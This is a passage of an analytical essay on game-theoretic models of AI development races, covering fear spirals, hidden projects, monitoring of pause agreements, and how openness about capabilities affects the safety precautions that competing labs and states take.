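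For racing to spread, each player must also be uncertain about the other's cost. Suppose it is common knowledge that one player's cost is 1, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. That player's only reason to build is the 1.25 percent chance that its rival is a dominant-strategy type. This chance makes building worth 0.22 to the player, less than its cost of 1, so it can refrain. Its rival knows this and can refrain too, unless it is a dominant-strategy type. The same holds for any commonly known cost above 0.22, which covers 97 percent of types.

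Hoffman's first claim and this model describe different routes to a race. Sceptics who face a known optimist race because of the direct threat, without having to reason about what others might fear. The spiral matters when nobody has declared that they are seeking a singleton, but nobody can rule out that someone is. It may be weaker in a race for a singleton than in an arms race, because a country that builds the weapon in Baliga and Sjöström's game is safe from the loss *d*, while a project that joins a race can still lose everything.

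### Can the players talk their way out?

An arms-control treaty that nobody can enforce is only talk, and talk looks useless here. Each player wants its rival not to arm, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to send the most reassuring message available. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under one obvious code, in which players whose cost of arming is below some level say "Hawk" and those above it say "Dove", an arms race is certain.

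A stranger code works better. Players with the lowest costs say "Dove" but intend to build, players with high costs say "Dove" and intend not to, and only those in between say "Hawk". If both players say "Hawk", neither builds. If only one says "Hawk", both build. If both say "Dove", each does what it intended.

The in-between players say "Hawk" because they care most about matching their rival's action, and the two sides always act alike after a "Hawk". The rest say "Dove" because they care more about keeping the rival unarmed, and "Dove" achieves that more often. These messages stop the spiral because the nearly willing players no longer say "Dove". A high-cost player who hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either very willing to build or not willing at all, so fear can't spread through the nearly willing players to the cautious ones.

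The results below come from solving their equations for the example with costs from 0 to 8. If the two sides don't talk, the chance that neither builds is zero in every row.

| Dominant-strategy types | Say "Dove" and build | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove" and refrain | Chance that neither side builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80 | 15% | 7% | 78% | 62% |
| 1 in 800 | 6% | 2% | 92% | 85% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 95% |

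Talk works only if dominant-strategy types are rare, because high-cost players lose *d* when they meet an insincere dove and accept that risk only if it seldom happens. If dominant-strategy types make up more than about 7.5 percent in this example, no arrangement of this kind exists. Even when one does, talk can fail. The one-in-80 case has another equilibrium with the same code but different dividing lines, in which the chance that neither side builds is just under half.

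Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of player in past negotiations. Churchill acted as a sincere dove in 1912 when he proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, while Germany took a hawkish stance. Hitler acted as an insincere dove in 1935 when he signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms-control talks with it. These cases show that each tactic occurs, but a few cases chosen to fit the model can't show that it explains them.

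The problem for AI projects is that an optimist does best by sounding peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk keeps an arms race from being certain, dominant-strategy types, which arm whatever their rival does, must sometimes arm against a trusting rival, because they would never reveal their type. In the one-in-80 case, one side arms alone in 23 percent of pairings. Every type still does better on average than in a certain arms race, but that average is less reassuring when losing means a rival's permanent singleton.

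### The effect of numbers

Baliga and Sjöström's game has only two players, but there are many more AI projects. If each of *N* projects independently has a 5 percent chance of being an optimist, the chance that at least one is an optimist is 1 − 0.95^*N*. That is 23 percent for five projects and 64 percent for twenty. So a group can be more likely than not to contain an optimist even when the typical project is very cautious.

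Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same formula for a related problem. Several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All want what is best for everybody, but each estimates the step's value with random error. If the step is harmful, one person's overestimate can be enough to make it happen. With four people and a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about half.

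One example from Bostrom and colleagues comes close to defensive racing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

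AI projects may differ in motive from the people in the unilateralist's curse. In the curse, whoever acts has made a mistake about the common good, but an optimist may have made no mistake and may simply care more about being in control than others do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people facing the curse should ask what it implies if they turn out to be the only one in favour of acting. Under their assumptions, someone in a group of four should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 1, while someone acting alone would need an estimate above only 0. A selfish project has reason to take this advice if its optimism rests on a technical forecast that every other project rejects, because it will suffer if the forecast is wrong, but the others' disagreement gives it no reason to reconsider if its optimism rests on what it wants.

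They also propose a moral principle of conformity, under which people who care about the common good hold back from acting alone. They concede that some historical cases are awkward for it, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed. An optimist seeking sole control is unlikely to feel bound by the principle anyway.

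The 23 and 64 percent figures depend on the projects' opinions being independent, which is doubtful because AI developers read the same research and hire from one another. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a discovery that makes sole control look easy to achieve, and each project has an even chance of becoming an optimist if the discovery comes and no chance otherwise. Each project's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one optimist is now about 10 percent, whether there are five projects or twenty. When optimists do appear among twenty projects, though, there are about ten of them. Selection could instead make optimists more likely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they had already judged it a bad idea and never acquired the means. If AI projects form in the same way, those in the race will be more optimistic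 than people in general.

Baliga and Sjöström also assume that the two players' costs are independent, arguing that costs depend on things peculiar to each country or leader, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear state. Their *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009) allows the players' types to be correlated, as they might be if both sides wanted the same oil field and neither knew exactly what it was worth. In the example with costs from 0 to 12, under 5 percent of types built when costs were independent. If each player's cost is instead a shared figure plus a small private deviation, a player with a middling cost thinks it as likely as not that its rival's cost is a little lower than its own. The cut-off then rises from 0.57 to 5.05, and 42 percent of types build. Shared evidence can therefore make sceptics more afraid of one another even while making it less likely that any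 optimist exists.

Extra rivals may do more to frighten sceptics than to reassure them. If the same example has a third player, with independent costs, and one armed rival is enough to inflict the full loss, the share of types that build jumps from under 5 percent to 80 percent. This simple extension is not Baliga and Sjöström's. It still treats building as complete protection, and it ignores that each extra racer lowers the others' odds when only one can win.

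### When fear makes a rival back down

Everything so far assumes that *d* is larger than μ, so that a rival's effort makes one's own effort more worthwhile. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. If μ is larger than *d*, a rival's effort makes one's own less worthwhile, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants to keep going only if the other swerves. Two countries might each want to send soldiers into a disputed territory if the other stayed away, but would rather give it up than go to war.

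In the earlier model of a race for a singleton, the projects' actions are complements if the multipolar world is valuable enough compared with controlling the singleton. Defensive racers exist only under that same condition. Projects with little to lose in the multipolar world are playing a game closer to chicken.

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström describe how fear spreads in that case. Suppose that μ is 10, *d* is 4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12. Players with costs below 4 build whatever their rival does. Players with costs between 8 and 10 would build against an idle rival, but they give up for fear of meeting one of these determined builders. Their retreat makes building safer, so players with costs between 4 and 6 build too. The process settles with players building if their costs are below 6.67, which is 56 percent of types.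 If nobody had been afraid of a rival building, 83 percent would have built.

With complements, a reputation for determination frightens the other side into arming. With substitutes, Baliga and Sjöström find, the side with the fiercer reputation grows bolder and the other grows more timid. People who argue that an all-out national effort would make rivals give up are assuming substitutes, while those who expect it to provoke a race are assuming complements. Baliga and Sjöström associate the slide into the First World War with complements and the failure to deter Hitler with substitutes.

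In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), Baliga and Sjostrom derive the two cases from a bargaining game. The actions are complements if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. A race for a singleton offers a large advantage to whoever gets there first, but it is much less clear that the damage would be small. Two all-out projects might end in war or in a system that nobody controls, and a sceptic who took those dangers seriously might yield.

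A project may not know which kind of rival it has. *The Hobbesian Trap* models a small country deciding how much to invest in a weapons programme that may fail. The country faces a great power that could be fearful, and attack if it thinks the weapons probably exist, or greedy, and attack if it thinks they probably don't. The small country's best policy can be to invest just enough to deter a greedy power without alarming a fearful one, and then reveal nothing, in which case nobody attacks. Baliga and Sjöström show that if inspectors published whether the weapons existed, a fearful power would attack an armed country and a greedy power would attack an unarmed one.

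## What does fear of an unknown project add?

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players know who their rivals are and are uncertain only about what those rivals want. Hoffman's second claim, in *Paths to singleton*, is that when projects can hide, each must also fear the most ambitious of the rivals it doesn't know about.

The greatest threat to a sceptic is the project that would sacrifice the most for sole control. If every project is visible, the sceptic need only compare the projects it sees. If some can hide, it must also consider projects that may exist out of sight. Considering more projects can't lower the maximum, so possible hidden projects either raise the greatest threat or leave it unchanged. How much they matter depends on how likely they are to exist.

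Hoffman says that secrecy amplifies the effect of disagreement, so his second claim builds on his first. If everyone agreed that sole control wasn't worth pursuing, a hidden project would be no more alarming than a visible one. Secrecy also adds little if an optimist is already racing openly. It matters most when all the visible projects seem to be run by sceptics.

### Existence, aims, progress and techniques

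A project can hide its existence, its goals, its progress or how its systems work. Hoffman's claim is about projects that hide their existence. These include a secret programme inside a well-known company or ministry, because rivals who watch the parent organisation learn nothing about the programme.

A known state's hidden aims can cause a similar fear, but its rivals at least know whom to watch. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that doesn't know whether the state would use it to violate the rival's sovereignty. Because the rival knows that the state exists, the state can try to prove that it is restrained, which a project that nobody knows about can't do.

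Hidden progress creates pressure even between two projects that know each other well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to human-level AI in which a player who can't tell how close its rival is to deployment has a reason to deploy early. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is years away, the leader can wait. Hidden techniques mainly affect whether a leader can stay ahead. Hoffman points out that when trade secrets leak, other teams can catch up by researching things they already know will work. His second claim doesn't depend on either kind of secrecy, though a project that hides its existence will usually hide its progress and techniques as well.

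### The chance of a hidden optimist

Suppose a sceptic can think of ten places where an unseen project might be at work. It gives each place a 20 percent chance of containing a project, and any such project a 25 percent chance of being an optimist. Each place then has a 5 percent chance of containing an optimist, and the chance of at least one optimist among the ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. If better detection halves the chance of a project in each place to 10 percent, the chance of at least one optimist falls to 22 percent.

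These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but the survey would have missed any programme that was kept hidden.

A 40 percent chance of a racing rival is not enough to make the sceptic race. In the earlier payoff example, staying out gives it 70 if nobody else races and 14 if somebody does, while racing gives it 59 and 19. If the chance of a racing rival is *r*, staying out is worth 70 − 56*r* and racing is worth 59 − 40*r*, so racing is better only when *r* exceeds 11/16, or about 69 percent. At 40 percent, the sceptic expects about 48 from staying out and 43 from racing. The possibility of a hidden optimist therefore lowers its expected payoff by about 22 points.

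The project would race if the cost were low enough. Before costs, racing is worth 24 + 16*r*, or 30.4 when *r* is 40 percent. A project with a cost between 24 and 30.4 would race if it feared a hidden racing rival, but not if it knew it had no racing rivals.

The sceptic might also believe that hidden projects are more ambitious than visible ones. If 55 percent of them were optimists instead of 25 percent, the chance of at least one optimist would reach 69 percent. This belief is somewhat plausible, since a project that wants sole control has the most to fear from being noticed. *Chasing Contests* (2024) describes a similar motive in business, where newcomers often keep a low profile so that incumbents don't hinder them. But secrecy makes it harder to succeed. Hoffman notes that the best researchers want to join the most advanced projects, and that a project can't have prestige unless people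 know about it. He also expects others to notice large purchases of computing hardware.

Mutual suspicion can amplify a modest fear of a hidden project. Suppose the sceptic also has one visible rival, and each knows only that the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 40. Neither would start a race, because racing alone is worth only 24. But each fears a hidden optimist, so each will race if its own cost is below 30.4. Each considers it 36 percent likely that the other's cost is that low, which raises the chance that the sceptic faces at least one racer to 62 percent. At that chance, racing is justified for both at costs up to 33.9, which raises the chance to about 76 percent. The sceptic with a cost of 35 now races too, even if there is no hidden project.

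All these figures are calculated as if several racers were a single rival, which exaggerates the motive to join them. If three racers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, suspicion stops spreading at a cost of about 32.5 and the original sceptic stays out. When all racers have equal odds, adding more possible hidden projects or raising the share of optimists among them never makes racing worth more than about 30 to the sceptic, because each additional racer also lowers the sceptic's chance of winning. The sceptic therefore has more reason to race against one rival that very probably exists than against many that are each unlikely to exist.

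### Is an unseen rival worse than a visible one?

The sceptic responds to its own estimate of the chance that an optimist exists, which is 40 percent whether or not one does. If an optimist hid so well that nobody considered that it might exist, nobody would race defensively against it. The second claim therefore holds only if projects know that secrecy is possible.

Secrecy can also prevent a race. If every project were visible, the sceptic would race the 40 percent of the time that it found an optimist, and stay out otherwise. Under secrecy, with its cost of 35, it never races. A more willing sceptic, with a cost of 28, always races under secrecy, although 60 percent of the time it has nobody to race against. Each loses about two points on average by not knowing whether it has a rival. Secrecy therefore pushes projects into racing if they were already close to it, and keeps more reluctant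 ones out of races they would have joined.

Economists have studied a related problem in *preemption games*, where whoever moves first takes the prize but moving too early wastes some of it. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) model two competitors who enter at random, secret times. Each learns that the other exists only when the other moves and ends the game. They find that this secrecy tends to reduce the waste.

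In *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game*, De Angelis and Ekström (2019) study two investors who want the same opportunity, each unsure whether the other exists. In one of their examples, entering costs 1 and the value of the opportunity fluctuates. An investor certain of having no rival would wait until the value reached 2. Two investors certain of each other would both enter immediately and split whatever the opportunity was then worth. By their formulas, if each sees a 40 percent chance of a rival, both wait until the value reaches about 1.23. After that, each may enter whenever the value sets a new high, choosing the moment partly at random so that the other can't enter just before.

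A possible rival therefore hurries an investor, but less than a rival known to exist would. If two investors differ in how likely they think competition is, the more suspicious one moves more readily. An investor who sees a 40 percent chance of competition moves at twice the rate of one who sees 20 percent. An AI race might likewise start with the most suspicious project instead of the most ambitious one. The comparison is loose because an investor who loses is no worse off than if the opportunity had never existed, while a project that loses to a singleton also loses the place it would have had in a multipolar world.

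### What silence proves

In De Angelis and Ekström's game, suspicion fades if the value climbs and nobody moves, because a real rival would probably have acted by then. The 40 percent suspicion drops to 11 percent by the time the value reaches 1.5, and to about 1 percent by 1.8.

AI projects can't rely on this reasoning to the same extent, because a hidden project may do nothing visible until it has almost won. The absence of visible signs is then evidence only if somebody has looked for a project. Suppose an intelligence agency searches one of the ten places, with a 56 percent chance of finding a project if one is there. If it finds nothing, the chance that a project exists there falls from 20 to 10 percent. Ten such searches that all find nothing lower the total risk from 40 to 22 percent. The total risk would fall to about 6 percent if the searches were 90 percent reliable, but only to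 about 38 percent if they were 10 percent reliable.

The best-hidden projects are the most likely to escape a search, and they may also be the most determined. Still, a sceptic would be wrong to treat every empty search as proof of concealment. Even when a search finds a project, that project has only a 25 percent chance of being an optimist in the example.

More information doesn't always reduce the risk of conflict. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) includes a model, written with Thomas Jensen, in which one state makes a demand of another without knowing how willing it is to fight. Complete information would bring peace, but a clearer signal that still leaves some doubt can make war more likely. So one can't infer the effect of partial transparency from the effect of complete transparency. The model is about bargaining, though, and doesn't show that better detection would speed up an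 AI race.

### Bargaining with nobody in particular

A sceptic who knows its rival can try to stop it without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this as an advantage of restraint, since a state that isn't racing has additional ways to stop an opponent that is. Most of these require knowing who the opponent is. Projects can't unite against a front-runner they haven't detected, and Hoffman says that persuasion works only if they can identify the likely candidates. Racing, however, works even if the sceptic doesn't know who or where the rival is.

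This removes options that might have been better than both racing and doing nothing. It doesn't make racing better than doing nothing, and at 40 percent the sceptic in the example still does nothing. Some alternatives to both remain, because general barriers don't need a target either. Hoffman mentions stronger cybersecurity, which would make it harder for any AI to seize computers, and regulation against an AI monopoly.

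Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model the fear of secret arming between states that know each other. In their model, peace prevails if a state's investment in arms is perfectly visible, because the threat of a preventive war deters any investment large enough to upset the balance of power. If the investment can escape detection, a state may try to finish arming before its rivals find out. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence, and so may attack a state that isn't arming. But they can't attack a completely unknown project, because they have no target.

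Deterrence doesn't need perfect detection if the parties know each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, either of which might secretly continue. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. With no monitoring, both race. Monitoring deters cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret advance in time for the other country to restart its own programme. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

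The 32 percent applies to countries that don't value winning very highly. If an undetected advance were worth 6.0 to a country, deterring it would take a 70 percent chance of detection under Gan's formula. Computing power also grows during the pause, so a secret effort catches up faster the later it starts. The follower needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years, and by then deterring it takes about twice as much monitoring. Gan's inspectors know which two countries to inspect. A third project that nobody knows about hasn't signed any agreement, and the two countries can't threaten to punish it.

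Secrecy can also weaken the fear of starting a race, which otherwise discourages states from arming. Balsgaard repeats Baliga and Sjöström's arms game indefinitely, so a state that arms today can expect its rival to arm tomorrow. Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the gain from arming alone is 0.2 and the loss from being left behind is 0.6. In the one-off game, a third of states arm, including 20 percent that would arm whatever their rival did. If the game is repeated and each state values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, his formula gives only 11 percent. Balsgaard offers this as an explanation of why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

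In that model, each state responds to what its rival did in earlier periods. If a state could arm without its rival finding out, the rival wouldn't retaliate and the restraint would weaken. Balsgaard finds a similar effect from pacifists, who would never arm in return. They make an arms race less likely in the one-off game but more likely in the repeated game, where aggressive states have less reason to fear retaliation.

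### Does racing breed secrecy?

Racing and secrecy could reinforce each other if racing leads projects to hide and hidden projects lead others to race. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to promote secrecy, and they worry mainly that this would make it harder to debate the dangers publicly. A racing project also has its own reasons to hide, because a visible lead encourages rivals to copy or sabotage it. Hoffman points out that suppression favours less detectable routes, which would also make projects more hidden.

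The hidden-project example shows how such a loop might work. It began with a 20 percent chance of a project in each of ten places and a 25 percent chance that any such project was an optimist. If frightened sceptics begin to race in secret as well, the share of hidden projects that are racing might rise to 50 percent, and the chance of at least one racer would go from 40 to 65 percent. If the race then drives more projects underground and the chance of a project in each place rises to 25 percent, the total reaches 74 percent. That is above the 69 percent threshold, although the number of optimists need not have changed. (As before, this treats several racers as one rival.)

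The loop could stop because hidden projects find it harder to recruit, and because a project that hopes to make its rivals give up needs them to see its lead. Rendall and colleagues write that AI development does not yet show the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They take this as one sign that the United States and China may not yet be racing, so it doesn't show how secretive the two would become if they were.

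Hiding may also be less useful than it seems. In De Angelis and Ekström's game, two investors who each think there is a 40 percent chance of a rival each expect 60 percent of a lone investor's payoff, and this doesn't change if one of them announces itself. They rush to move at once only when each is certain that the other exists. An AI project risks more than these investors by announcing itself, because its rivals can sabotage it as well as race it.

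## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, secrecy can make the race safer, although so far it has mostly looked like a danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams racing to build AI tend to take greater risks the more they know about their own abilities and one another's.

### Trading safety for speed

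In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

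A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* *enmity*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. When μ is small, that is enough for even a weak team to win by dropping precautions, but when μ is large, capability usually decides the race.

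Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. Either no team knows any capability, not even its own, or each knows only its own, or all capabilities are public. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
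| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability. Such a team expects to win half the time, and cutting corners would put all those wins at risk. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners, because it seldom wins and its lack of precautions matters only if it does. With enmity at 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. Even a team with the highest possible capability takes no more care than it would have taken in ignorance, so strong teams don't compensate for weak ones.

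Making all capabilities public makes a race more dangerous when μ is high, but safer when μ and enmity are both low, as the fourth row of the table shows. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance of a close finish, but the chance that two teams are both weak falls to a quarter, so raising μ reduces the danger less when capabilities are public.

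Extra teams usually increase the danger. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is 60 percent when teams have no information and about 67 percent in the other two conditions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

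A commenter on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, doubts the result about a team's own capability. In the model, each team picks its safety level once and keeps to it. A real lab might invest much more in safety if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous, which they could do only if they knew how far they had progressed. The commenter accepts that this objection doesn't affect the result about knowing rivals' capabilities.

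### When the best team can lose

The result about rivals also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead make the chance of winning depend on the gap between the scores.

Their model has two states. As before, each has a capability *x* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, which leaves it with a performance of *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 then wins with probability

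*P* = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is *decisiveness*, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. Enmity, now written η, works as before, so state 1 expects

*s*₁*P* + (1 − η)*s*₂(1 − *P*).

Decisiveness, *m*, determines what a state can gain by lowering its safety. Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions and η is 0.9, so each expects a payoff of 0.55. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its payoff falls to 0.52 when *m* is 1, because the extra risk outweighs a slightly better chance of winning. When *m* is 20, its payoff rises to 0.80.

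As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.22 and a 78 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk.

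The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and sets its safety at 0.5. The laggard could win by setting its own safety just below 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with only 0.05 for losing. If the leader instead sets its safety at 0.22, the laggard would have to go below 0.02 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing. If the lead is 0.9, the leader can take full precautions, because the laggard would have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win and can expect 0.1 from losing.

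Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capabilities, including their own, as for each to know only its own. Whether it is safer for states to also know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, sharing this knowledge is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As *m* approaches zero, the risk disappears in both conditions because cutting corners no longer brings any benefit.

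The switch happens because close rivals respond much faster than weak states do as the race becomes more random. Under the payoff formula, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to 1. With η at 0.9, this is 0.11 when *m* is 20, 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 1 when *m* is 2. More randomness therefore quickly removes the main danger of public information. When capabilities are private, the main danger is a weak state that gambles without knowing how far behind it is. Somewhat more randomness hardly changes that state's reasons for gambling, and it lets the state win more often.

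Public information may not be much worse than private information, even when decisiveness is high. In the limit where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about a 49 percent chance of disaster in the plotted case with either public or private information, and 20 percent with no information. The gap between public and private information is much wider when capability matters more, as in the table row where the risk rises from 8 percent with private information to 23 percent with public information.

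Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities early on, when research is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages or in a well-understood field. They illustrate this with nuclear, missile and space programmes. The advice is hard to follow because, as they acknowledge, decisiveness is difficult to measure. They also suggest that states might disagree about how decisive the race is. A state that thinks the race is mostly luck may still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. This is close to Hoffman's first claim in *Paths to singleton*, except that it concerns carelessness rather than racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave it to future work.

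### Different things to be open about

Both models cover only information about capability. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers several kinds of openness and comes to a different conclusion about each.

He worries most about openness in science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when advanced AI arrives. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a leader in a close race who does the work may lose the lead to a less careful team. The leader also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI a hundred times slower. And the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

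Published research also helps small projects, including hidden ones. In a simple model of Bostrom's, building an AI takes a certain number of key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each in the time available, while a team of ten has a 65 percent chance. If nobody publishes, the team has a 28 percent chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1 percent chance. If two of the ideas are already public, the team's chance rises to 65 percent and the lone researcher's to 10 percent. The lone researcher can use everyone else's work without revealing their own project. Bostrom adds that this applies if ideas are the bottleneck, and that openness favours those who are already rich and powerful if the bottleneck is computing power.

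Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps societies prepare and shows governments when they would need to step in, but he cites Armstrong and colleagues' result as a reason to fear that it could intensify a race. He considers openness about safety methods clearly good, provided it reveals little else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Projects whose goals appeal to many people would gain support, and rivals who expect to benefit from another project's success have less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it.

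An optimist would also announce agreeable goals, but some of the measures Bostrom suggests are harder to fake. If developers own shares in one another, for example, each gains something when a rival succeeds, whatever the rival says about its intentions. However, shares don't protect anyone from a winner powerful enough to ignore property rights.

Bostrom notes that research published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread anyway, so a developer might publish now and stop when the race gets close. But because the developer can reverse this policy, publishing now doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits later, and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons for openness.

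### Who races, and how carefully

These results are compatible with Hoffman's claim about secrecy, which concerns who starts racing. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, everyone is already racing and chooses only how carefully to do so. Nobody can stay out, racing costs no money, and there is no multipolar world to protect. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that they take entry into the race as given, and that if states had to choose how much to spend, the best choice for some might be not to take part.

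Openness can therefore affect the decision to start racing differently from the care taken afterwards. In the payoff example used earlier, the sceptic stops racing defensively once it expects life under its rival's singleton to be worth more than an eighth of winning, which in these models means enmity below 0.875. Suppose openness about the rival's aims lowers enmity from 1 to just below that level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 67 percent to 64 percent if teams know only their own capability, and to 62 percent if capabilities are public. But the same change keeps the sceptic out of the race, and an optimist with no rival has no reason to cut corners.

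Openness about capability can also lead a project that is too far behind to win to drop out, as in Naudé and Dimitri's contest, so the leader can be careful. If two projects learn that they are nearly level, neither has that reason to drop out, and both cut corners on safety.

An inspector who checks a project's aims will probably also learn how advanced it is. Suppose full disclosure makes a race less likely but more dangerous, and a disaster can happen only in a race. In the table's second row, disclosure raises the risk within a race from 33 to 42 percent, so it reduces the overall risk only if it makes a race at least a fifth less likely. In the third row, where the risk goes from 8 to 23 percent, disclosure would have to make a race almost two thirds less likely.

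The effect of sharing code is harder to predict. The optimist in the payoff example races alone only if it puts the chance of a singleton above two thirds. If shared code lets everyone keep up, the optimist's estimate might fall below that, and it would have no reason to start a race. But shared code also makes racing easier, which could turn some sceptics into optimists, and any race that still starts will be close.

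### Reacting to what a rival does

In two recent models, openness about progress makes a race safer because it lets rivals respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns a rival's position can use that information only to decide how hard to compete. If the contest unfolds over time, a firm can also slow down on the condition that its rival does too.

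*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Advancing the frontier of the technology may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where getting ahead of a stopped rival is no longer worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to follow soon enough if it stops.

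Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that would both do best to stop immediately if they trusted each other, but each suspects that its rival will keep racing no matter what. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

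This model comes closest among the recent ones to combining Hoffman's two claims, since a firm that never stops resembles an optimist and slow detection is a form of secrecy. But both firms are in the race from the start, and each knows the other exists. A firm that never stops is also irrational in the model, while Hoffman's optimist may be rational and just expect more from winning.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. When the danger is great enough, the firms can restrain each other without an agreement, because each has an interest in avoiding disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system. The longer it stays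 hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to stop holding back.

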